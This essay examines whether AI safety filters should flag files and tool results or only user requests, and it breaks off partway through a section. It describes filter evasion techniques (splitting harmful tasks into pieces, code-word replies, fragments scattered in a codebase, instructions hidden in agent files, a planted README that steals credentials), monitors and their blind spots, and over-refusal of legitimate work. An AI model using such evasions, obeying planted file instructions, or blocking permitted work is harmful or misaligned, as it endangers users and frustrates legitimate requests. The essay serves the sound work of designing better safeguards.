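# Should AI safety filters act on files and tool results, or only on what the user asks?

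## What safety filters read and what happens when they flag

Companies that offer AI models as a service usually also run safety filters, which are separate from the model that answers the user. A filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, and it looks for harmful content in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. In a plain chatbot, the filter reads little besides the user's messages and the model's replies. Assistants that open files, search the web and run programs also take in a lot of text that the user didn't write, and a filter can flag that text too.

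Suppose a programmer at a diagnostics company asks a coding assistant to rename a function. The assistant opens the file that contains the function. The same file has a table of pathogens, with strain names and toxin genes, because the company sells a test that detects them. A biology filter reads the file along with the rest of the conversation, the text crosses the filter's threshold, and the provider blocks the request. The programmer gets a notice about biological safety, even though the edit has nothing to do with biology.

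This invented example illustrates a real mechanism, but the amount of pathogen text needed to set off a real product's filter is not public.

### The parts of a context

A model's context is all the text it receives for one reply. Several people and programs contribute to it, and the user's share is often the smallest.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | In the renaming case |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The company that built the assistant | General rules for editing code |
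| Tool descriptions | The same company, or a third party that supplies the tool | How to search, open and edit files |
| User's messages | The user | The instruction to rename the function |
| Model's earlier replies and tool calls | The model | The command to open the file |
| Memory | Usually the model, in earlier sessions; sometimes the user | A note on the project's coding style |
| Files | Anyone who has ever edited the project | The pathogen table |
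| Search results and web pages | Mostly strangers | None |
| Tool results | A program, often passing on someone else's text | The list of lines where the old name occurs |

The request is what the user asks for in their own words. Ingested material is text that comes in from files, web pages, retrieved documents, memory or tool results. Here the request is one short sentence, while the ingested material may run to thousands of words.

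The model itself keeps nothing from one reply to the next. To continue a conversation, the application normally sends the whole history again with the new message at the end. The sample code in Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page of developer documentation from the company that makes the Claude models, does exactly this: it adds the user's latest message to the list of earlier ones and submits the full list. (Some interfaces store the history on the provider's servers and spare the application the upload, but the model still receives all of it.)

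An assistant with tools repeats this cycle many times within a single task. The first call to the model carries the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request, and the model answers with a search command. The application runs the search, appends the result and sends everything back. If the pathogen table comes in with the third of ten calls, a filter that reads the full context on each call reads the table eight times, and once more if the programmer then sends a thank-you message.

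### Three places where a refusal can arise

From the user's chair a refusal is a refusal, but three different mechanisms can produce one.

The answering model may decline a request on its own, because developers train models to refuse certain requests. This kind of refusal arrives as ordinary text in place of the answer. Anthropic lists it separately from refusals caused by its classifiers, which carry a machine-readable marker.

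Where the provider places a filter determines what it can read. An input filter runs before the model has written anything, so it can judge only the input. An output filter reads what the model writes, often while the reply is still streaming to the user. In the renaming case, it would find little more than a new function name. A third arrangement reads input and output together, which helps when a reply is unclear on its own. For example, "raise it to 37 degrees" could refer to bread dough or a bacterial culture, and only the conversation shows which.

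OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, describes classifiers that monitor the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it generates text. If a pattern in these activations suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the output while a separate check examines the content itself. If that check confirms the harm, the system blocks the generation; otherwise the output resumes.

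The third mechanism, an action gate, checks an agent's proposed action before it runs. An agent is a model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Microsoft offers a gate on Foundry, its platform for hosted models, where a control at the "tool call" point examines the action and the data that the agent proposes to send to a tool. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* tells developers whose agents can take sensitive security actions to build their own gate. The gate should compare each proposed tool call with the approved scope of the work, deny unauthorized calls, hold ambiguous or high-risk changes for a human, and block by default when the review is unavailable. OpenAI says this review is separate from its own safeguards. In the renaming case, a gate would receive an edit that swaps one identifier for another.

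OpenAI runs a misalignment monitor for Astra that reads the agent's reasoning and actions, along with the conversation's inputs and outputs, and looks for behavior outside the user's instructions, such as destructive changes nobody asked for. The monitor resembles an action gate, but it runs alongside the agent instead of in front of it, so harmful actions can occur before it intervenes, as OpenAI concedes. It can pause the conversation. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* tells users to open the findings, compare them with what they intended, and resume if the actions were safe. In the API, the interface through which other software calls the model, the conversation ends with an error and cannot resume.

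### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A filter typically gives text a score and flags it when the score crosses a threshold. Google's *Safety and content filters* shows a sample result in which the filter blocks a model's response that scored 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. A higher probability doesn't always mean greater severity. Google's *Safety settings*, which covers the Gemini API, illustrates this with one sentence about a robot punching the speaker and another about a robot slashing the speaker up. The punch might score as more probably unsafe, although a reader may well find the slashing worse. The filters described there use only probability to decide what to block.

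A filter can flag something acceptable (a false positive) or fail to flag something harmful (a false negative). False positives usually lead to over-refusal, meaning the provider refuses or blocks work it had no reason to stop. Lowering a given filter's threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and providers of the most capable models openly choose to err on the side of flagging. Anthropic calls the blocking safeguards on its Fable models "intentionally broad" in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. In the system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that the cyber safeguards on the Sol version block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on previous models, and admits that this creates friction for benign users.

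### What Anthropic's filters read

Anthropic is unusually explicit about what its filters read. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, its help page for two of its current models, explains that automated checks run on every user request and cover everything the model reads. This includes memory, web search results, files and content from connectors, which link the assistant to outside services such as a mailbox, so "a fallback can be triggered by content you didn't type". The page for the Fable models has nearly the same sentence. Both statements were online in October 2026.

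The topics that can trigger a flag depend on the model. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic lists dual-use requests (those with both peaceful and harmful applications) in virology, toxicology and molecular design. Opus 5 is less capable in biology and has lighter safeguards there, so a biology question does not send its users to another model. The pathogen table could therefore stop the renaming on Opus 5.5 but not on Opus 5.

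Text can trigger a filter even when its subject isn't dangerous. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, a help page for an earlier model, Anthropic warned that its filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons were sensitive to patterns resembling attempts to hide a message. Its examples included Base64 strings (a common way of writing binary data as text), hexadecimal sequences and git commit hashes (the identifiers that version-control software gives to every saved change). All three are common in code repositories. Anthropic advised users who needed such content to surround it with an explanation of its purpose, which is easier to do in a typed message than in a tool's output.

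Anthropic does not explain on these pages whether the classifiers receive information about where a passage came from, or whether they give less weight to a sentence in a file than to the same sentence typed by the user.

### What follows a flag

When a filter flags a developer's request, the API reports success (HTTP status code 200) and returns a normal response whose `stop_reason` field contains the word `refusal`, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* (November 2026 version). Monitoring that counts errors will miss the flag. A second field, `stop_details`, holds a category and a short explanation for human readers. Five categories have names, and for most of them the help page for Opus 5.5 shows where Anthropic's own apps send a flagged request.

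| Category | What it covers | Where a flagged Opus 5.5 request goes |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Malware, exploit development and similar | Opus 4.8 |
| `bio` | Biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Opus 5 |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Opus 5 |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Getting the model to reproduce its internal reasoning | Nowhere; Anthropic blocks it outright |
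| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | Not stated |

The category can also be empty when the refusal fits none of these. For every named category except `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic notes that benign work can also trigger it. For `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic tells developers to also check system prompts, tool descriptions and skills (packaged sets of instructions for the model), because the wording that triggered the refusal may be there.

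The explanation in Anthropic's sample response reads, "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." This attributes the refusal to the request, though the filter may have reacted to a file, and none of the response's fields identifies the passage responsible. The programmer in the renaming case would learn that the category was `bio` but would have to guess that the table triggered the filter.

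A refusal can come before the model has written anything or in the middle of its answer, and in the second case Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial text. The usual next step is fallback, which passes the flagged request to another, usually less capable, model. Written out by hand, it takes three steps:

1. The application checks the response for the `refusal` marker.
2. It sends the same request again, with the name of another model.
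3. It keeps the conversation on that model for the turns that follow.

Developers can have either Anthropic's servers or its SDK retry a declined request on another model. If they set the `fallbacks` option to `"default"`, the API picks a model suited to the flagged category. They can also name up to three models, which the API tries in order. The response identifies the model that answered, or returns the last refusal if every model declines. Only a safety classifier triggers a retry, so if a model refuses because of its training, the developer receives that refusal as an ordinary text answer.

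In step two, the second model receives the same context, including the pathogen table. Fallback works because Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability. Opus 5 does not fall back to another model on biology questions, so it would most likely carry out the renaming. The programmer then gets a somewhat worse answer instead of none, which matters little for this task but would matter more for a hard debugging problem in the same file.

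Anthropic's apps have fallback on by default and notify users when the model switches, but API customers have to set it up. If app users turn fallback off, a flag pauses the conversation, and they can either edit the message and try again or send it to a less capable model themselves. Anthropic tells API developers to reset the conversation after a refusal, because continuing with the same history leads to more refusals. It also bills some flagged requests and may route later turns straight to the fallback model.

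### What OpenAI, Google and Microsoft document

OpenAI explains how its filters work in more detail than Anthropic does, but says less about what content they cover. For biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, OpenAI runs a two-stage system that scans the messages in every conversation with Astra. A fast classifier first checks whether the content belongs to one of these fields. If it does, a specially trained model that OpenAI calls a safety reasoner places the generated response in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if it is high-risk.

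In the renaming case, the pathogen table could well send the conversation to the second stage, but that stage judges the response, which is just a renamed function, so the design as described would let the work through. OpenAI does not specify whether "messages" includes files and tool results, or how much of the conversation the second stage takes into account. OpenAI also warned in *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the system card, that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that does not appear directly related to cybersecurity.

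OpenAI's filters also use an account's recent requests, which are outside the current context. In a June 2026 version of its help page on additional safety checks, OpenAI listed two triggers for them, the content of the current request or response and a high volume of recent requests from the account that its systems had identified as potentially risky. In the second case, the checks could temporarily run on every request from that account to certain GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. In the July version, *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*, OpenAI advises blocked users to ask for less and to supply "only the context needed" to make their aim clear. This suggests that surplus material can make a block more likely, though OpenAI does not say so.

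OpenAI states in its developer documentation for GPT-5 that it sorts "requests" into risk thresholds. Programmers use "request" for the entire API call, including every file and tool result in it, but the word could also mean only the sentence the user typed, and OpenAI does not say which it means. The 2025 system card for its first Codex coding agent was clearer, describing two monitors aimed at what the user wanted. One looked for user attempts to generate malware, and the other flagged whether "a given user task or prompt" broke OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that by the time of GPT-5.3-Codex in early 2026, the company was rerouting suspicious traffic to an older model based on account-level checks, and planned to move to request-level checks in most cases.

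Google's filters for its Gemini models can block the input or the response. A block on the Gemini API returns an error (status code 400), whereas Anthropic returns a success code. The adjustable categories, such as harassment and dangerous content, are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, while protections against what Google calls core harms, including child safety, always stay on. Google says that on Google Cloud, the adjustable filters score the model's response and the fixed filter on prompts catches mostly child sexual abuse material. With those defaults, none of the filters Google describes would stop the renaming. But a developer who turns on the dangerous-content filter in the Gemini API can't tell from Google's settings page whether an uploaded file or a tool result counts as "input".

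Microsoft comes closest to listing which parts of the context its filters can read. Its controls can act at four points: the user's input, the tool call, the tool response (the content that a tool returns to the agent) and the final output. The two tool points are in preview and exist only for agents. Developers can therefore set separate controls on ingested material, at least when it arrives through a tool. The default policies for Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, are simpler. They cover user prompts and model completions, and Microsoft returns an error that names the category that triggered the filter. Microsoft designed another control, Task Adherence, to find mismatches between what an agent does with its tools and what the user asked for, rather than to find dangerous subjects.

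### The question in exact form

Every one of these filters takes some text, computes a score and raises a flag when the score passes a threshold. The provider has two decisions to make, and together they fix the filter's scope. It must decide which text may raise a flag, and it must decide what the flag is about. For the renaming case, the same flag could stand for any of four claims:

- The file contains dangerous biological material. (Arguably true.)
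- The user is asking for help with dangerous biology. (False.)
- The model's response gives such help. (False.)
- The agent's next action would do harm. (False.)

A filter that reads the whole context can serve any of the four purposes, so how much it reads does not determine what its flag means. The provider has to choose a purpose before anyone can say whether the block on the renaming was a false positive. If the flag is about the file, the filter was right, and the mistake was refusing the programmer because of it.

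## The case for checking the whole context

The simplest way to spare the programmer would be to keep the file away from the filter. The filter would then read one typed sentence about renaming a function, find no biology in it, and let the work through. Providers have reasons for not doing this, and the reasons form a single argument with five premises:

1. A user can put the request in a file and type only "do what the notes say".
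2. A user can spread a harmful request over pieces that each look harmless.
3. Some answers are recognisable as harmful only beside the material they draw on.
4. The filter can't verify who wrote a file.
5. For the gravest harms, a missed case costs far more than a false alarm.

On this view, the filter should check everything the model reads. But a reason to check that material may not justify raising a flag based on it alone.

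### A request placed in a file

If a user uploads a document and types "do what the notes say", a filter that checks only typed text will find nothing harmful, even if the notes contain harmful instructions. The model also receives the notes, and the user has told it to follow them.

Models are normally supposed to treat instructions inside files as information, not commands. OpenAI included this rule in the 2024 edition of its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. But explicit instructions in unquoted text can override the rule, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. "Do what the notes say" is such an instruction, so the notes become part of the user's request.

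Criminals already keep instructions in files. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes an extortionist who used Claude Code, the company's coding agent, against what may have been 17 or more organisations in one month. The extortionist wrote operating instructions into a CLAUDE.md file, which guides the agent in every interaction. The file contained attack methods, a scheme for ranking targets, and a cover story about authorised security testing. A filter that checked only typed messages would have missed this incriminating text. Anthropic didn't publish the messages the extortionist typed alongside the file, so the case doesn't prove that they would have looked innocent on their own.

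A filter can't always tell from the typed message whether it needs to read a file. It could open files only when the message clearly tells the model to follow them, as "do what the notes say" does, which would leave the pathogen table unread during a renaming. But requests like "fix the bug described in the ticket" and "carry on from yesterday" leave only part of the task to ingested material, and a coding agent follows its standing instructions without anyone mentioning them. The filter would have to read the material to find out how much the user had left to it. This is a reason to read files, but not to flag a file that nobody told the model to follow.

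### A harmful request in pieces

In September 2025, a group that was probably Chinese used Claude Code against about 30 companies and government bodies, according to MITRE, an organisation that catalogues cyberattacks. Anthropic reported that the operators broke their attacks into small, innocent-looking tasks and hid the overall purpose from the model.

A model can split up the harmful task for the attacker. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a benchmark of such attacks, used an OpenAI model from 2024 to divide each of 253 harmful agent tasks into three to nine subtasks, six on average. The model saw only the harmful task and a description of the environment, which is about what a real attacker would have. It had to write the subtasks so that no single one contained the capability and the details that make it harmful.

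In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested several monitors, which are filters that follow an agent's run message by message, on 582 harmful tasks split into pieces and 583 harmless counterparts. One monitor read only the agent's current message. Another read the whole conversation so far and judged what the pieces added up to. With thresholds set to flag at most 10% of harmless runs, the first monitor caught 78% of the harmful runs and the second caught 96%.

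But the second monitor tended to flag too soon. Even at the threshold with the best timing, in only 17% of harmful runs did its first flag fall between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the goal. The researchers inspected a sample of early flags from their monitors and found that many were on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

There are two good objections to drawing much from this. More text can distract a filter, and Pramod and colleagues cite work by Arike and colleagues (2026) in which monitors often did better when they saw less. An attacker can also put each piece of a request in a separate conversation, so that no single context contains the whole. When it launched Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to catch attacks that run across many requests. An attacker who uses a separate conversation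 for each piece also loses the model's help in fitting the pieces together. So reading the whole context catches only some split requests, but these include the easiest ones to carry out.

In this benchmark, the harmful pieces came from the user's own messages, so the result directly supports checking the conversation history, but supports checking files only by analogy.

### Answers that make sense only beside their source

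The third premise has the most measurement behind it, because Anthropic redesigned its filters on account of it.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described the earlier design, which paired an input filter with an output filter. Neither filter received the text that the other checked. A language model generated training examples for them from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. The output filter updated its score with every token (a word or part of a word) so that it could stop a reply midway.

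Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype that guarded against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works on most questions in a field. Anthropic estimates that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product. A later version for chemical weapons raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7%. In automated tests, the guarded model refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without filters.

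*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two kinds of attack that got past an earlier design, which was vulnerable because its output filter couldn't see the user's prompt. In one, the user had the model disguise its answer with code words or riddles, so the reply looked harmless without the prompt. In the other, the user scattered fragments of a harmful question through an ordinary codebase and told the model to put them together. The input filter processed every fragment but didn't detect the question, so giving a filter access to a text doesn't guarantee that it will recognise what the parts mean together.

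Anthropic's remedy was the exchange classifier, which checks the prompt first and then evaluates each part of the reply alongside the prompt as the model writes. Fragments that seemed innocuous in the prompt often become recognisable once the model starts to assemble them, and code words are easier to interpret next to the text that introduced them. The classifier needed no special training because the existing input filter already worked well when Anthropic gave it the reply too.

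The exchange classifier cost half as much again to run as the old pair, so the company looked for savings. It first put a smaller classifier in front, which read every exchange and passed about 10% of them to a larger one. In the final version, a linear probe takes over the first stage. The probe computes a weighted sum of the answering model's internal activations, which the model produces anyway, so the extra cost is close to zero. About 5.5% of traffic crosses the probe's threshold and goes to a separate classifier. The system then combines the two raw scores:

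$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\, z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\, z_{\text{classifier}}$$

The model's activations at any point depend on everything it has read so far, so a file in the context can affect the probe's score even if nobody designed the filter with files in mind.

| System | What it reads | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refusals in production traffic | Computing cost (first system = 100) |
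|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | The prompt alone; the reply alone | 0.0187 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | The prompt, then the reply beside it | 0.0089 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage exchange classifier | The same, with a smaller classifier first | 0.0088 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | Activations for all traffic; prompt and reply for suspicious exchanges | 0.0051 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

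A serious vulnerability here is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives. The first row shows Anthropic's rebuild of the 2025 design, so its refusal rate differs from the 0.38 figure.

The robustness figures rest on very few events. Attackers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the old pair and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four, so the improvement could easily be luck. The three later systems together had eight in 993,000 queries, when at the old rate there would have been nearly 19. That difference is less likely to be luck, although Anthropic changed the bounties and some of the test questions between tests, and the systems guarded different models. Experts outside the bounty programme also found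 universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

The refusal rates are more interesting for the renaming case. The filter that read prompt and reply together refused about half as much production traffic as the two filters that read them separately, so a filter can read more without refusing more. But these rates are averages over all traffic, and most users never work with a pathogen table. Sharma and colleagues found the rise in refusals more noticeable on chemistry questions.

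Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that hid both question and reply. If evading filters makes answers too inaccurate to be useful, a filter that uses little compute and checks only the reply might be enough. But Cunningham and colleagues take the gap between the two attacks as a sign that someone will find a third that reduces accuracy less.

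The attackers in these tests wrote the whole prompt themselves, so the experiments never separated a user's request from a stranger's file. They support the claim that a filter often needs the input to understand the reply. Applying this to files takes only a small further inference. If the key to the code words is in an uploaded document, a filter that skips documents can't decode the reply, just as the old output filter couldn't.

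### Files without a known author

The fourth premise rules out treating files more leniently than typed text on the ground that a stranger probably wrote them. If a provider did so, a user with bad intentions would move the request into a file.

Filters often can't tell where a file begins. According to *Prompt-in-Content Attacks* (2025), many platforms join the system instructions, the user's question and the uploaded document into a single prompt without strict separation. Some applications keep the parts separate, but this only shows that a text arrived as an upload or a search result, not whether the user, a colleague or a criminal wrote it.

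The wording of a request doesn't always show whether it is safe to carry out. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tests cases where a user asks an agent to open a project and follow its README, the file that explains how to set the project up. In one test, the README leads the agent to run a script that steals the user's login credentials. The user is the victim in this case, but a user who intended harm could also tell an agent to follow a file.

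However, a filter that can't establish that a stranger wrote a file also can't establish that the user did. This uncertainty is a reason to check files, but not to hold the user responsible for their contents. A defender can answer that a block needn't accuse anyone, because stopping the credential theft is right whoever wrote the README. But that doesn't justify blocking the programmer in the renaming case, where there is no harmful action to stop.

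### The price of a miss

The fifth premise is about costs, and a little arithmetic makes it precise. Let $p$ be the probability that an exchange is really harmful, $C_m$ the cost of missing it if it is, and $C_f$ the cost of a false alarm if it isn't. Flagging is the better choice when

$$p\,C_m > (1-p)\,C_f, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p > \frac{C_f}{C_f + C_m}.$$

If a miss were a million times as bad as an interrupted task, it would be worth flagging content with about a one-in-a-million chance of being dangerous. Nobody knows the real ratio, but it is surely large for help with a biological weapon.

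Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin", a band of requests that the filters block even though they are probably benign. A jailbreak that gets only slightly past the filters then reaches requests that are unlikely to do harm. Anthropic went further with biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched the model with almost all biology questions blocked because misuse could be catastrophic. At launch, Fable 5's safeguards as a whole triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

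A miss can also harm the provider and its users. In June 2026 the US government learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. The government imposed export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for all users until July 1. In Anthropic's own tests, several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and by its account the miss revealed no dangerous capability unique to Fable 5. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but, as it acknowledges, flags more benign requests during routine coding and debugging.

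An obvious objection to the formula is that a large enough $C_m$ would justify blocking everything, including harmless requests. False alarms add up over millions of users, and a better filter can avoid many of them without letting much more harm through. In August 2026, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe benign uses in detail and then retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, while the classifier still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research content. If those tests are right, most of the earlier fallbacks had added little safety.

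Anthropic argues that the better classifier didn't exist in June and waiting for it would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Fallback also makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the user still gets an answer. Both points seem fair, but they justify a broad filter only temporarily and in fields where a miss could be catastrophic.

### Material that is unlawful in itself

Possessing or passing on child abuse imagery is a crime in many countries, and a harmless purpose is not a general defence. A request to crop or describe such an image doesn't make it acceptable for a provider to process it, so a filter can flag the image even when the request is harmless.

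Google hosts Anthropic's models for its cloud customers and runs a check of this kind on requests to Claude. Google Cloud's *Safety classifiers for Claude in Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* explains that the check covers only the images in a request, not the model's output, and is separate from Anthropic's own filters. When the check flags an image, Google blocks the request and returns the reason `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`. This label refers to the content, whereas Anthropic's sample message attributes the refusal to the request. A false positive is also simpler here than in biology, because it means the classifier misidentified the picture. Even a correct flag doesn't show who put the image in the request.

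OpenAI treats this material as an exception too. In the 2025 edition of the Model Spec, as Mowshowitz summarises it in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, sexual content involving minors is the only category that the model may not transform even when the user supplies it. The model may transform other restricted content that a user supplies, such as hazardous information. These rules apply to the answering model, not to filters, but they suggest that editing the file with the pathogen table would be permitted even if the table counted as hazardous information.

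### What the premises establish

Together, the first four premises show that a filter has to be able to read files and tool results. Otherwise anyone can evade it by moving the request, or the key to the answer, into a file. The premises don't show that this material should be enough for a flag when neither the request nor the reply is harmful.

The benchmark by Pramod and colleagues shows that a monitor can read the whole context while judging only the agent's current action. The benchmark also includes runs in which someone has planted a malicious instruction in a tool result. In the harmful runs the agent obeys the instruction. In the harmless ones it refuses and finishes the user's task, so the planted text is present in both. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it rated a randomly chosen harmful run above a randomly chosen harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. The monitor that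 read everything and judged what the content added up to scored 0.52. A second monitor that read the same text but judged only the current action scored 0.985. On the requests split into pieces, judging only the current action lowered the score slightly, from 0.960 to 0.952.

These results have limits. A single model wrote all the runs, and the researchers don't claim that the monitors would withstand a determined attacker. On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the first harmful step.

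Under the fifth premise, a tiny probability of harm is enough to justify a flag when a miss is catastrophic. But $p$ is the probability of harm given everything the filter has read, so the premise doesn't justify a flag based on the material alone. An instruction file like the extortionist's raises $p$ for almost any request that comes with it. A pathogen table in a diagnostics company's code raises it very little, and a request to rename a function, with a reply that does only that, is evidence that the edit is harmless. A filter that blocks the edit because of the table ignores that evidence.

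## Harmful requests and harmful material

A conversation can involve something dangerous in three ways. The user can ask for it ("write me a protocol for making this toxin"). The user can mention it ("why do export rules cover this toxin?"). Or the user can have the model handle text that contains it, as when a programmer asks the model to rename a function in a file that also lists toxin genes. The toxin's name may appear in all three cases, so a filter that reacts to the name treats them alike.

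### Asking, mentioning and handling

Philosophers of language distinguish using a word from mentioning it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng et al., 2024) tested whether language models make this distinction when they classify text, as filters do. The models classified counterspeech, which are replies that repeat a hateful or false claim to reject it. GPT-4, the best model tested, mistook mention for use in 20% of the replies to hate speech and 23% of the replies to misinformation.

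The researchers also asked GPT-4 directly whether each text was hateful or misinforming. It wrongly flagged 8.9% of the counterspeech as hate and 10.2% as misinformation. These errors were more than three times as common on replies where it had also mistaken mention for use (15.8% compared with 4.5%). GPT-4 wrongly flagged 25% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and about 10% of the rest, even though quotation marks should make a mention easier to spot. One likely reason is that people tend to quote the worst language word for word.

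Gligorić and colleagues fixed much of this by giving GPT-4 a definition of the distinction, some worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. False flags fell to 1.6% for hate speech and 4.2% for misinformation, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80% to 78%. GPT-4 is an old model, so the rates are weak evidence about filters in 2026. The improvement is better evidence, because it came from instructions and examples alone. But the researchers warn that harmful content could get through disguised as counterspeech.

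Giving an AI a file that contains harmful material is even less like making a harmful request than mentioning such material is. A user who mentions a toxin has at least brought up the subject, but a user who shares a file may have typed nothing about toxins and may not know that the file discusses them. If a filter scores the file as though the user had typed it, it confuses mention with use on a larger scale.

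### Four test cases

The request and the material can each be a problem without the other:

| | Harmless material | Dangerous material |
|---|---|---|
| **Acceptable request** | Fix the spelling in a cake recipe | Rename a function in a file with a pathogen table |
| **Harmful request** | Add code that steals passwords to an ordinary web page | Turn these notes on a toxin into a working protocol |

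A filter that flags harmful requests should flag the bottom row, and one that flags harmful material should flag the right-hand column, so the two give different results for the renaming and the password thief. Most over-refusal problems come from the top right cell. Four cases in or near that cell are useful tests for any filter design.

| Case | What the user types | What the material contains | What should happen |
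|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | "Rename this function" | A table of pathogens and toxin genes | The model makes the edit |
| Summary | "Summarise this report" | A chapter of instructions for making a nerve agent | The model summarises the report without passing on usable instructions |
| Notes | "Do what the notes say" | A request for working ransomware | The filter or the model stops it |
| Planted text | "Sort these invoices by date" | An alarming passage that someone else inserted to set off a filter | The model sorts the invoices |

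The notes case belongs in the bottom right cell because the user has adopted the notes as instructions. A filter therefore can't sort the cases by the typed sentence alone. It can't sort them by the material alone either, because a dangerous file appears in both right-hand cells.

The request is acceptable in all three of the other cases. In the renaming and planted-text cases, the model can do the whole job without repeating any of the dangerous text, but in the summary case some of it may end up in the reply.

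### What a dangerous file reveals about its user

A provider might accept that asking an AI to process a file about toxins is different from asking it how to make one, and still treat the file as a clue. People who want to make a toxin are presumably more likely than others to have such files. How useful this clue is depends on how rare misusers are, as an odds calculation with invented numbers shows.

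Suppose there is one misuser for every 100,000 honest users, and a misuser is 30 times as likely as an honest user to have a dangerous file in the context. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by this ratio:

$$\frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 30 = \frac{30}{100{,}000}, \quad\text{a probability of about } 0.03\%.$$

Now suppose an explicit request for harm is 5,000 times as likely to come from a misuser. That alone gives odds of 1 to 20, or about 5%. If the two clues are independent, the ratios multiply, and the odds become 150,000 to 100,000, or 60%. Counting people makes this easier to follow:

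| What the filter has found | Misusers | Honest users | Chance that the user is a misuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 10 | 1,000,000 | 0.001% |
| A dangerous file | 6 | 20,000 | 0.03% |
| An explicit harmful message | 5 | 100 | 5% |
| Both, if independent | 3 | 2 | 60% |

A filter that blocked everyone with a dangerous file would stop 20,000 honest people and six misusers. Having such a file does make misuse more likely, but honest users so outnumber misusers that they still make up nearly everyone who has one.

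The 60% depends heavily on independence, meaning that honest users who send an explicit message are no more likely than other honest users to have a dangerous file, and that the same holds among misusers. This is usually false for honest users. The 100 who send such messages may well be toxicologists and security researchers, who also have the files. Independence puts only two of them in the last row. If the real number is 60, the last row has three misusers and 60 honest users, and the chance that a user in that row is a misuser is back to about 5%, the same as from the message alone.

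Treating the message and the file as independent can also underestimate the risk. Misusers and honest users may type "do what the notes say" equally often, so the sentence alone is no evidence of misuse. But if the notes contain a request for ransomware, the combination is far more suspicious than the file alone. Perhaps two misusers and 20 honest users would send that combination, so about 9% of its senders would be misusers. A filter that scores the message and the file separately and then multiplies the results would miss this, because the added suspicion comes from the user telling the model to carry out the request in the file.

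The ratio of 30 also depends on the file having something to do with the user. If a stranger inserted the alarming passage, it is as likely to appear in an honest user's folder as in anyone else's. The ratio is then close to 1, and the passage provides almost no evidence about the person sorting invoices.

The earlier threshold formula uses the probability that the exchange is harmful, but the table's 0.03% is the probability that the user is a misuser. A provider could argue that 0.03% is still too high for biological weapons. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.01%, and the file alone puts the user above it. But even a real bioterrorist gains nothing from a renamed function, so the reply is harmless whoever the user is. Suspicion of the user might still be a reason to examine the account.

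### How harmless words come to cause refusals

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation of why dangerous vocabulary counts against a user, whether or not it should. They studied trained refusal, not filters, and tested it on typed queries without any files.

Developers teach a model to refuse by training it on harmful queries paired with refusals. They usually mix in ordinary queries paired with helpful answers so that the model stays useful. Training then minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

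$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{harmful queries, refused}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ordinary queries, answered}}$$

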